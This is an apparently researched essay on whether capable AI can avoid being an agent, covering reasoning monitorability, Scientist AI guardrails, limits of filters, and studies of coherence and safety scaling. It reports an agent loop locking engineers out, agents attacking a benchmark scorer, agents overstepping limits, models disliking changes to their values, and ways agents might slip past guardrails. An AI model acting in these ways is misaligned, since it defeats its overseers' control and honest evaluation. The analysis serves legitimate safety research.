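Looped models are another concern because they pass their internal activity through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry that companies will copy such designs and extend them until people can't read any of the reasoning steps. The designs tested so far have not had such a drastic effect. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* found that monitorability was stable on most tasks but lower on some under stress tests.

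*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one token at a time. Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, but this model wrote less reasoning than an ordinary Gemma model and was about as easy to monitor. One possible reason is that it still wrote its blocks in order, so later blocks built on earlier ones.

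Comparable measurements would make a decline easier to notice. OpenAI has released many of its tests for other developers to use and added results for older models, including o3 and GPT-5, to its published reports.

If models do write down less of their reasoning, researchers may have to look for it inside the network. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) reported a small set of internal representations that a model can put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the thoughts people can describe and deliberately reason with, unlike the brain activity that controls posture. Once "France" is active in this set, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers stopped Claude from using the set, it still spoke fluently but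 lost much of its ability to reason deliberately.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the finding in light of a theory of human consciousness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They wrote the commentary after several rounds of discussion with one of the Anthropic researchers, who were still revising their own report, partly in response to the two scientists' questions. For monitoring, the important question is whether a plan to deceive someone would have to pass through these representations, not whether Claude is conscious. If so, the representations could reveal intentions that the model never writes down. But much of a model's processing happens outside them, and a habit learned in training might not need deliberate reasoning.

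## Can AI be highly capable without being an agent?

Several researchers have proposed AI systems that would know and reason about the world as well as an agent does, but would not choose their outputs to bring about particular effects. If such a system had no goals, nobody would need to search it for hidden plans.

### Tools and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished agents from tools in a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. Google Maps is a tool in his sense. It compares routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky suggested that a much more capable AI could work the same way, by calculating which action would best serve a stated purpose and showing the answer to a person instead of acting on it.

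In 2019, Drexler proposed getting general ability from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. One service might read X-rays, another might design bridges, and others would develop new services as people asked for them. Some services could be agents, such as a robot that cleans a hospital ward, but the collection could eventually do almost any task without any part of it pursuing an overall goal.

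Drexler's example of a safe service is machine translation, which could become far better than human translation. To translate a contract or a joke well, a system may need to know a great deal about law, history and human nature. Drexler argues that such broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task.

He also considers systems that give advice. If developers reward an investment adviser for the money its clients eventually make, the adviser may learn to frighten them into choosing the plan it rates highest. Developers could instead score each plan by the results it would have if a client followed it. The adviser would then gain nothing by frightening clients, because the score wouldn't depend on whether they agree.

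Drexler acknowledges that AI services could help people build dangerous agents or commit crimes. He says researchers need to study how to keep a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

### Which part of agency to remove

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances. To deliberately escape human control, an AI system would need an aim, a way to work out how to achieve it, and some means of acting. Removing any one of these should therefore prevent most losses of control, although people could still misuse the system.

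Some of these factors are harder to remove than others. Developers can limit intelligence by restricting a system's knowledge to one field, but an AI that knows only protein chemistry can't help with much else. Developers also can't remove every affordance from a system whose answers people read. Scientist AI, the main proposal of Bengio and colleagues, keeps the intelligence and removes the goal-directedness.

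A Scientist AI would have a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect people to use a Scientist AI to speed up scientific research, to check the actions that AI agents propose, and to study how to build more capable AI safely.

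They argue that such a system could help design experiments even though nobody had trained it to pursue discoveries. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely, and a treated mouse has a 90% chance of recovering under one theory and 10% under the other. Treating the mouse would provide about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right, while an experiment for which both theories make the same predictions would provide none. A short program can calculate these numbers from the AI's probabilities and recommend treating the mouse.

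### Does knowing the world require agency?

Scientist AI can work only if a system can understand the world without pursuing goals in it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. It does not prove the converse, that a system with an accurate model must pursue goals.

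Their agents receive goals made of steps. A goal's depth is the number of steps an agent must complete in order. Goals can also offer alternatives, so a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

The theorem requires a minimum level of competence, which Richens and colleagues call a regret bound. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If a robot's best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.1, it must succeed at least 72% of the time.

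An observer can then recover the agent's model from the points where its choices switch, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. The observer asks for either of two results, that the door opens on at most 60 of the next 100 pulls or that it opens on more than 60, and the agent has to commit to one of them with its first move. Changing the number 60 until the agent switches shows roughly how often the lever works. The error in such an estimate satisfies

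error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability that an action has a particular result.

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and 0.75 points at depth 10,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have a model accurate to within about 7 points if it achieves that rate on goals of depth 1,001.

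Agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely each result is, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover useful probabilities from its choices. The main theorem also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, that the environment's laws never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption fails in real environments because some changes, such as a house burning down, are irreversible. In experiments, however, the researchers recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the competence the theorem requires.

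This undermines the hope of building a broadly competent agent that knows too little to be dangerous. But the theorem doesn't imply that every system with a world model is an agent. A weather simulation contains a detailed model of the atmosphere but has no goals. Richens and colleagues describe planning as using a world model and a goal to work out a policy, so a system with only the model lacks something an agent needs. The theorem leaves open whether a system could learn a model of the whole world, including its people, without also acquiring goals.

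### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A language model could acquire goals from its training data. It learns by predicting human writing, which is full of people pursuing their own aims, and it may learn to imitate those aims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the central component of a Scientist AI so that this is unlikely.

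They would first convert the training data into statements that are either true or false. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. For example, the data would record that in 2025 the Flat Earth Society published the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, without stating the claim itself as true. The predictor has to explain why people say what they say, and it must always consider that they may say it because it is true. Someone who asks about the shape of the Earth should then get the probability that it is flat, not an imitation of what people would answer. Likewise, the predictor would treat a murderer's diary as evidence about the murderer, not as an example to follow.

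The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from some starting assumptions and the data. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates these probabilities and its answers don't depend on the effects they will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for instance because the data are incomplete.

A predictor is called disinterested if it has no stake in what its predictions bring about. To achieve this, developers must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the consequences of using its answers. Suppose a predictor estimates the chance that a bank will fail, and depositors withdraw their money if the published estimate is high. If developers release several versions and keep whichever proves most accurate, they may favour a version that causes bank failures by predicting them. Under this rule, they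 can score the versions only against a fixed set of data from before the release. If the bank fails, the failure can enter the data for a later predictor as one more event to explain.

Training ignores the consequences of predictions, but the predictor can still forecast them. It predicts the effects of publishing one of its own answers in the same way as the effects of any other action. Sometimes more than one answer would be accurate. If the bank has a 5% chance of failing after a low forecast and a 95% chance after a high one, either "5%" or "95%" would be accurate once published. The choice between them therefore affects whether the bank is likely to fail. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the surrounding software, which must follow explicit rules written in code that people can read and audit. One such rule might be to publish the less harmful of the accurate forecasts.

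The paper also gives a mathematical version of the rule. Future chance events can be relabelled, for example by swapping heads and tails in every coin toss still to come. If the relabelling leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences its direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the marker to +10 from both sides, because any pull towards +10 on one side must be matched by an equal pull towards −10 on the other. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

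### The safety result and its assumptions

Training that never rewards harm might still accidentally produce a predictor whose errors cause it. The proposed system therefore includes a guardrail that uses the predictor to check the predictor's own answers. People specify a harmful event, and the guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so an answer that raised the probability from 1% to 2% would raise the log-odds by about 0.70.

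The guardrail can fail if the predictor underestimates the harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event, over the whole period of use, by more than a limit that people have chosen. They group predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and prove that at every stage of training

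probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions of C and R, so its value depends on whether they really are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks what a mental-health chatbot says to its users. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 people, it might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would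 be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. The errors of real networks often have a common cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages for that reason. If one predictor in a hundred had learned this, the share of dangerous predictors would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the training score barely penalises the harmful errors.

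They expect C to be small because nothing in training points towards the dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only through an accidental correlation. They accept that nobody can compute C or R directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

The argument also depends on the guardrail being good enough when the predictor's answers are ideal. Answers that are each acceptable could together create a serious risk. If a thousand answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the effects added up, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%. Bengio and colleagues treat the guardrail's adequacy as a condition that developers have to check separately for each use.

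Developers who doubt that C is small can rely on a simpler result. As computing power grows, the predictor's answers approach the ideal ones, so the system becomes safe in the limit if the guardrail is adequate for those ideal answers. This would be the opposite of the usual worry that AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable. But the result doesn't guarantee the safety of a predictor that is still some way from the limit, as every real one would be.

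Neither result covers mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or interactions between predictors. Both also concern a system that nobody has built. The paper sets requirements for converting the data but doesn't provide a finished method, and the predictor would not start from an existing language model. The theorem is best read as a guide to what developers would have to demonstrate.

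### When the predictor is part of something larger

A few lines of code could turn an honest predictor into part of an agent. The code lists possible actions, gets the predictor's estimate of how likely each is to achieve a goal, carries out the most promising one, and repeats the process with the result added to its next query. The whole system passes the causal test for agency proposed by Kenton and colleagues, because it would choose differently if its actions had different effects.

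Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that people might deliberately turn a Scientist AI into an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes. To prevent this, they proposed technical guardrails, secure control of access to the system, and laws.

The usual arguments about power-seeking apply to a loop that uses a predictor to choose the action most likely to achieve a goal. Suppose the goal is to finish a bridge on time. The predictor gives a 70% chance of success if engineers can pause the work and a 75% chance if the loop locks them out. The loop will lock them out, even though the predictor has no preference about the bridge and both estimates are accurate.

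| Arrangement | Where the goal comes from | What acts on the world | Is the deployed AI system an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist asks the predictor questions | The scientist | The scientist | No |
| A program repeatedly carries out the most promising action | The program's code | The program's tools | Yes |
| The predictor checks another AI agent's proposed actions | The other agent | The other agent, when the check allows it | Yes |
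| People direct a collection of bounded services | The people, with small goals inside some services | People and services | Parts of it may be, but not the whole unless the services start to pursue a shared goal |

The same predictor could be used in each of the first three arrangements. It can therefore be highly capable without being an agent, while a deployed system that contains it may be one. Showing that the predictor is safe on its own doesn't show that the system is safe, so a new assessment would be needed whenever someone connected the predictor to tools, gave it a memory or let a program act on its answers.

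Removing agency from the component still makes the system's goal easier to inspect. An ordinary AI agent's goal is somewhere in its trained network and may differ from the one its developers intended, whereas the loop's goal is in a line of code that anyone with access can read. Bengio and colleagues want any agency to be explicit like this, and they want a guardrail to check the loop's actions. Making the goal explicit helps against hidden goals but not against badly chosen ones, and an engineer who wrote "finish the bridge on time" might not notice what the instruction left out.

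### Would agents win anyway?

Someone may also turn a tool into an agent because agents are more profitable. In a well-known 2016 version of this argument, the essayist Gwern Branwen said that agents would outcompete tools at getting things done and at becoming more intelligent.

Agents work faster because nobody has to approve each step. If a job takes 200 steps and a person spends five minutes on each approval, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours. That delay hardly matters when each step is a month-long laboratory trial, but it is far too slow for a company defending its computers against a ten-minute attack.

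Drexler replies that competition provides little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. A company that decides once every few years whether to build a factory loses little by having people spend a week on the decision, and it can still automate the construction schedule. This reply is strongest for large, slow decisions. It is less reassuring about systems that make thousands of small ones, such as ad-buying programs, because those decisions can add up to a strategy that no person chose.

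One argument that agents will be more intelligent than non-agents is that they can decide what to learn. An agent can run the experiment that would settle a question, look up a missing fact, or practise a skill it lacks. In response to concerns of this kind, Bengio and colleagues say that the software around a predictor can also search databases, run simulations and gather information. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, it should be judged by whether predictions improve, not by its effects on the world.

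A disinterested predictor could do much of what a researcher does at a desk. But because it must not learn from the consequences of its outputs, developers could not use reinforcement learning to train it towards real-world goals, a method that has worked well for AI agents. It could learn about surgery from records of a million operations, for example, but developers could not reward it for operations that it had directed successfully. Whether it would fall far behind AI agents is an empirical question. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could in principle retain the predictive abilities of an ordinary language model, but they haven't tested this.

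The market has so far moved in the direction Gwern predicted. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents, and that competition between companies and countries was selecting for more autonomous systems. They don't expect safer designs to win on performance alone. They hope that if people can get most of the benefits of AI without agents, governments will find it easier to agree on rules against the most dangerous agents.

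### Can a weaker system guard a stronger one?

If companies build agents anyway, a Scientist AI could act as a filter that checks the agents' actions. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that such a filter can't be fully reliable if it has no access to the internals of the model it checks. Their proofs rely on assumptions from cryptography about which problems computers can't solve quickly.

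Filters can screen requests before they reach a language model. One result is that, if the filter must run much faster than the model, there are possible models for which an attacker can write harmful requests that no filter can distinguish from innocent ones. Only the model can do enough computation to uncover the harmful request. Companies usually want filters to be fast and cheap, because a filter that needed as much computing power as the model would roughly double the cost of each answer.

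Another result concerns filters that examine a model's answers, including filters with more computing time than the model. For any language model, there could be a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them apart from the first model's. The filter can't consult the standard of harm directly, much as a bank reviewing a business plan can't look up how the plan will affect its customers in ten years.

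Ball and colleagues apply these results to Scientist AI. They argue that a guardrail weaker than the agent can miss harmful requests, but if the guardrail is equally intelligent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. They similarly question using one Scientist AI to check another, since the first should already be trustworthy.

The theorems show that no general method can work for every possible model, but they don't show how often a filter would fail on a particular one. Ball and colleagues say the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but add that supposedly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. An agent trying to get past its guardrail might look for this kind of weakness. Bengio and colleagues leave deliberately deceptive queries outside their safety argument, so their theorem provides no defence against such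 an attempt.

The dilemma is less convincing. A company might use an agent as well as a predictor because the agent has practised a task, while the predictor has only been trained on descriptions of it. An honest predictor may also need a filter, because an honest answer can be harmful, as correct instructions for making a nerve agent would be.

Ball and colleagues also suggest that judging harm may itself require agency, because the only way to find out what some actions do is to carry them out. This is true of many new drugs, which people test on a few volunteers, stopping if something goes wrong. A predictor could recommend a trial and learn from the published results without conducting it. This would not work for an action whose first trial could be catastrophic, such as releasing a self-replicating organism, but an agent could not try that any more safely.

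A guardrail can also refuse whatever it can't assess. Bengio and colleagues recommend withholding answers when uncertainty is high and the stakes are serious. The theorem about requests doesn't rule out making a system safe this way, because it covers only filters that let most innocent requests through. But a filter that can't distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones can block the harmful ones only by blocking many innocent ones too. A laboratory that submits ten experiments a week could have people review every refusal, while a company with millions of customers would be under pressure to let doubtful requests through.

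## Do the properties rise together as models improve?

A highly capable predictor without goals exists only as a proposal, but engineers have already built systems with some of the four properties but not others. The table rates four kinds of these systems. A base model is a language model trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions or use tools. A program-search system, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones.

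| System | Agency | Unbounded goals | Opacity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Medium: it chooses moves for their outcomes, but only on the board | Low: its goal ends with the game | Low to medium: people can read the search code, but many engines judge positions with a neural network | None while it plays |
| Base model | Low: it continues a text, whatever the effect | None evident | High: nobody can fully explain its predictions | Low: it starts no research of its own |
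| Coding agent | High: it plans, acts and corrects itself over long tasks | Uncertain: most tasks have an end, but agents sometimes overstep their limits | High, though its written reasoning helps | Medium: it writes code for its successors, mostly under human direction |
| Program search | Low: it selects programs by their scores, but people fix every step of the loop | Partly: a faster program always scores higher, until the computing budget runs out | Mixed: the model is opaque, but people can read the programs | Medium, if the programs help to train AI models |

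These judgements are rough, but each mixed profile shows that one property can occur without another. The base model is opaque but has little agency. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers", meaning they move from one state to the next without steering towards a result. The chess engine plans but doesn't improve itself, and an older engine with hand-written rules for judging positions isn't opaque either. Program search can speed up AI development without making any decisions outside its loop.

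Coding agents come closest to having all four properties, but their capacity for self-improvement lags behind the rest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems worked autonomously for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%. On a separate Epoch AI benchmark, AI systems showed little evidence of learning from experience, so an agent may work alone for a long time without getting better at the work.

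The table includes no agent that can handle many kinds of task and whose workings people understand. The least opaque system is also one of the narrowest. It shows that planning in chess doesn't require opacity, but it gives little evidence about whether a general agent could plan without being opaque.

### One general dimension and a weaker second one

Researchers look for patterns in the scores of many models to find out what usually happens, because individual examples show only what is possible. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. The method then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible.

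The first component explained about half the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Epoch AI gives no percentage for the second component, but plots it against components from random data of the same shape and calls it "borderline significant". The remaining components looked like noise.

The second component gave its largest positive weights to agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and its negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was probably aiming for this profile.

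This is modest evidence that skill at agentic tasks can vary separately from general ability. The data were patchy, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. Studies of this kind also disagree about the number of dimensions. *ADELE technical blog* cites two from 2023, one that found three dimensions (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one.

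A second analysis by Epoch AI compared tests in pairs. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, where 1 means two tests rank the models identically. However, Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when the models were released years apart, because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability among children aged five to fifteen, but hardly at all among ten-year-olds.

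A general dimension also doesn't imply that models have every ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. These tests also measure capability, not how much a model would do unasked, whether its goals have limits, or how well people understand it. Everitt and colleagues' block-building tests, which separate effort from ability, are closer to what an analysis of those properties would need, but they cover only eight models.

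### Do safer scores come with capability?

Some tests do try to measure propensities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether scores on safety tests merely reflect general ability. They combined 12 ability tests into one capability score, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance in test results across 26 chat models, and then checked how closely scores on each safety test followed it. They reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

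| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | It seeks less power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
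| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The positive correlations are about as high as the average correlation of 0.68 between ordinary ability tests. Developers could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right, and more capable models do this better. The sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI tests measure how a model behaves, and the more capable models of 2024 did worse on them.

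The power-seeking result is easy to overstate because the correlation compares only the order of the models. It can be strong even when the best and worst models behave almost alike, and Ren and colleagues note that MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models.

Two scores can also be correlated because of how one of them is calculated. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. In language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also rewards a model for being right, so it partly measures accuracy. A researcher could mistakenly build a similar overlap into a measure of agency by counting every completed task as a sign of it.

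Later studies have found that safety scores vary along more than one dimension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three, which fit best, explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a higher refusal score isn't simply an improvement.

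The evidence is less consistent for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks for agent safety and declined to infer a common safety factor. Two of the safety measures correlated positively with general ability, while a third, which concerns harmful tasks, correlated negatively. Excluding Meta's models changed that pattern. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks in a small group of models also disappeared in a group of 18. If a few models can create or remove a pattern, it is too early to say that safety in agents generally rises or falls with capability.

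### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

The arguments about power-seeking concern systems that pursue goals consistently. Researchers disagree about whether models become more consistent, or "coherent", as they improve, partly because they measure different things.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, call a model's preferences coherent if they fit a single ranking of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

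They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the preferences.

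The fit improved steadily with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of them. The largest models also picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, did so in 36.6%.

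Although larger models had more coherent preferences, they were also more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, and their liking for other kinds of power did not change with scale. They were more averse to future changes in their own values as well. This resembles the goal preservation Omohundro predicted, although disliking a described change is much weaker than acting to prevent it.

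### Do their errors become more random?

Hägele and colleagues study errors instead of preferences. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and divide its error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from each other. Their measure is

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so it scores 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so it scores 1. Both have an average squared error of 9.

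The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain this, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about equally accurate, but their errors were noticeably more scattered. In an extreme example, Sonnet 4's answer to a question about being disconnected changed in almost every sample.

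Longer reasoning may not cause the error-incoherence, though. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced it in every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps when a model gets confused on a particular attempt, it both reasons for longer and answers more erratically.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

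Error-incoherence can rise without behaviour becoming more erratic. If training reduces squared bias from 9 to 1 and leaves variance at 1, total error falls from 10 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 10% to 50%. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical definition of "incoherence" is uninteresting and that the presentation blurs it with the everyday meaning.

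Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measure only partly supports this. A model that always calls Sydney the capital of Australia makes a consistent error without pursuing any goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried many methods, so a measure of variation in their actions could have made them look incoherent even though nearly all of them were trying to get information about the scorer. The agents' behaviour also fits training that rewards the wrong thing, a problem that Hägele and colleagues say their tasks hardly involved. They worry that bias from this source would come to dominate as models improve.

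### Can both findings be right?

The two results are compatible because preferences can be stable while errors vary. A beginner at chess wants to win every game but blunders in a different way each time. The studies also tested different kinds of answers. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked for a single letter, A or B, while Hägele and colleagues found the most scattered errors after long reasoning. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still make scattered errors during a task that takes hours.

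*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) challenges Mazeika and colleagues more directly. It repeated their procedure with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices on average, but it also reports a gap between these preferences and what the models do. A ranking that predicts a model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to its actions.

Other studies varied the questions. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses "ladders" of statements that change by degrees, as injuries might range from a bruise to a broken leg, and compares each step with 30 fixed statements. A model with coherent values should respond sensibly as the steps get worse. The models were less coherent than earlier work had claimed, and reasoning seemed to matter more for coherence than scale did. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models in six kinds of trade-off and found a statistically significant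 link between the intensity of the scenario and the model's choice in only 23 of the 48 combinations. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), six models gave numerical judgements that didn't fit a single utility function, and rewording the question sometimes reversed which offer a model preferred.

Preferences can also fail a stricter test without forming cycles. If a model has a single ranking with the usual kind of random noise, and it prefers tea to coffee 80% of the time and coffee to juice 70% of the time, it should prefer tea to juice at least 80% of the time. Preferring tea to juice only 60% of the time would break this rule, even though tea would still come first and juice last. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations in every model and dataset it tested, which no single ranking with such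 noise could explain. So a model can switch between several rankings and still have a cycle rate below 1%.

Larger models seem to give more consistent answers to a fixed set of simple choices. There is much weaker evidence that they apply the same values across different kinds of questions, or that they act on the values their answers express. Arguments about power-seeking depend on both of these kinds of consistency.

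### Why commercial models can't settle the question

A strong correlation between capability and agency could have more than one cause. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all.

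Suppose four companies have budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and each spends half on scientific reasoning and half on autonomy. If the scores are proportional to spending, the two properties correlate perfectly across the companies, even though neither improves the other and any company could have paid for one without the other.

Epoch AI sees the Claudiness dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers AI companies' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence, because they would need such data less if every skill improved together. But they might spend this much even if training on one task helped a lot with others.

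One test would be to give models a task unlike anything in their training and see whether general ability predicts their scores. Outsiders can't easily identify such a task because they don't know what the models were trained on. Well-known tests may also be unrepresentative, because tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

An experiment would be more informative than another correlation. Researchers could take one base model, train one copy to answer scientific questions and another to complete long tasks with tools, and compare the two on knowledge, persistence and respect for limits. If the first copy became as persistent as the second when given tools, agency would seem to come with capability, at least at that scale. If it didn't, the usual correlation would be due more to what developers choose to train models to do. Correlations among existing models also leave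 out designs that nobody has built, such as Scientist AI.
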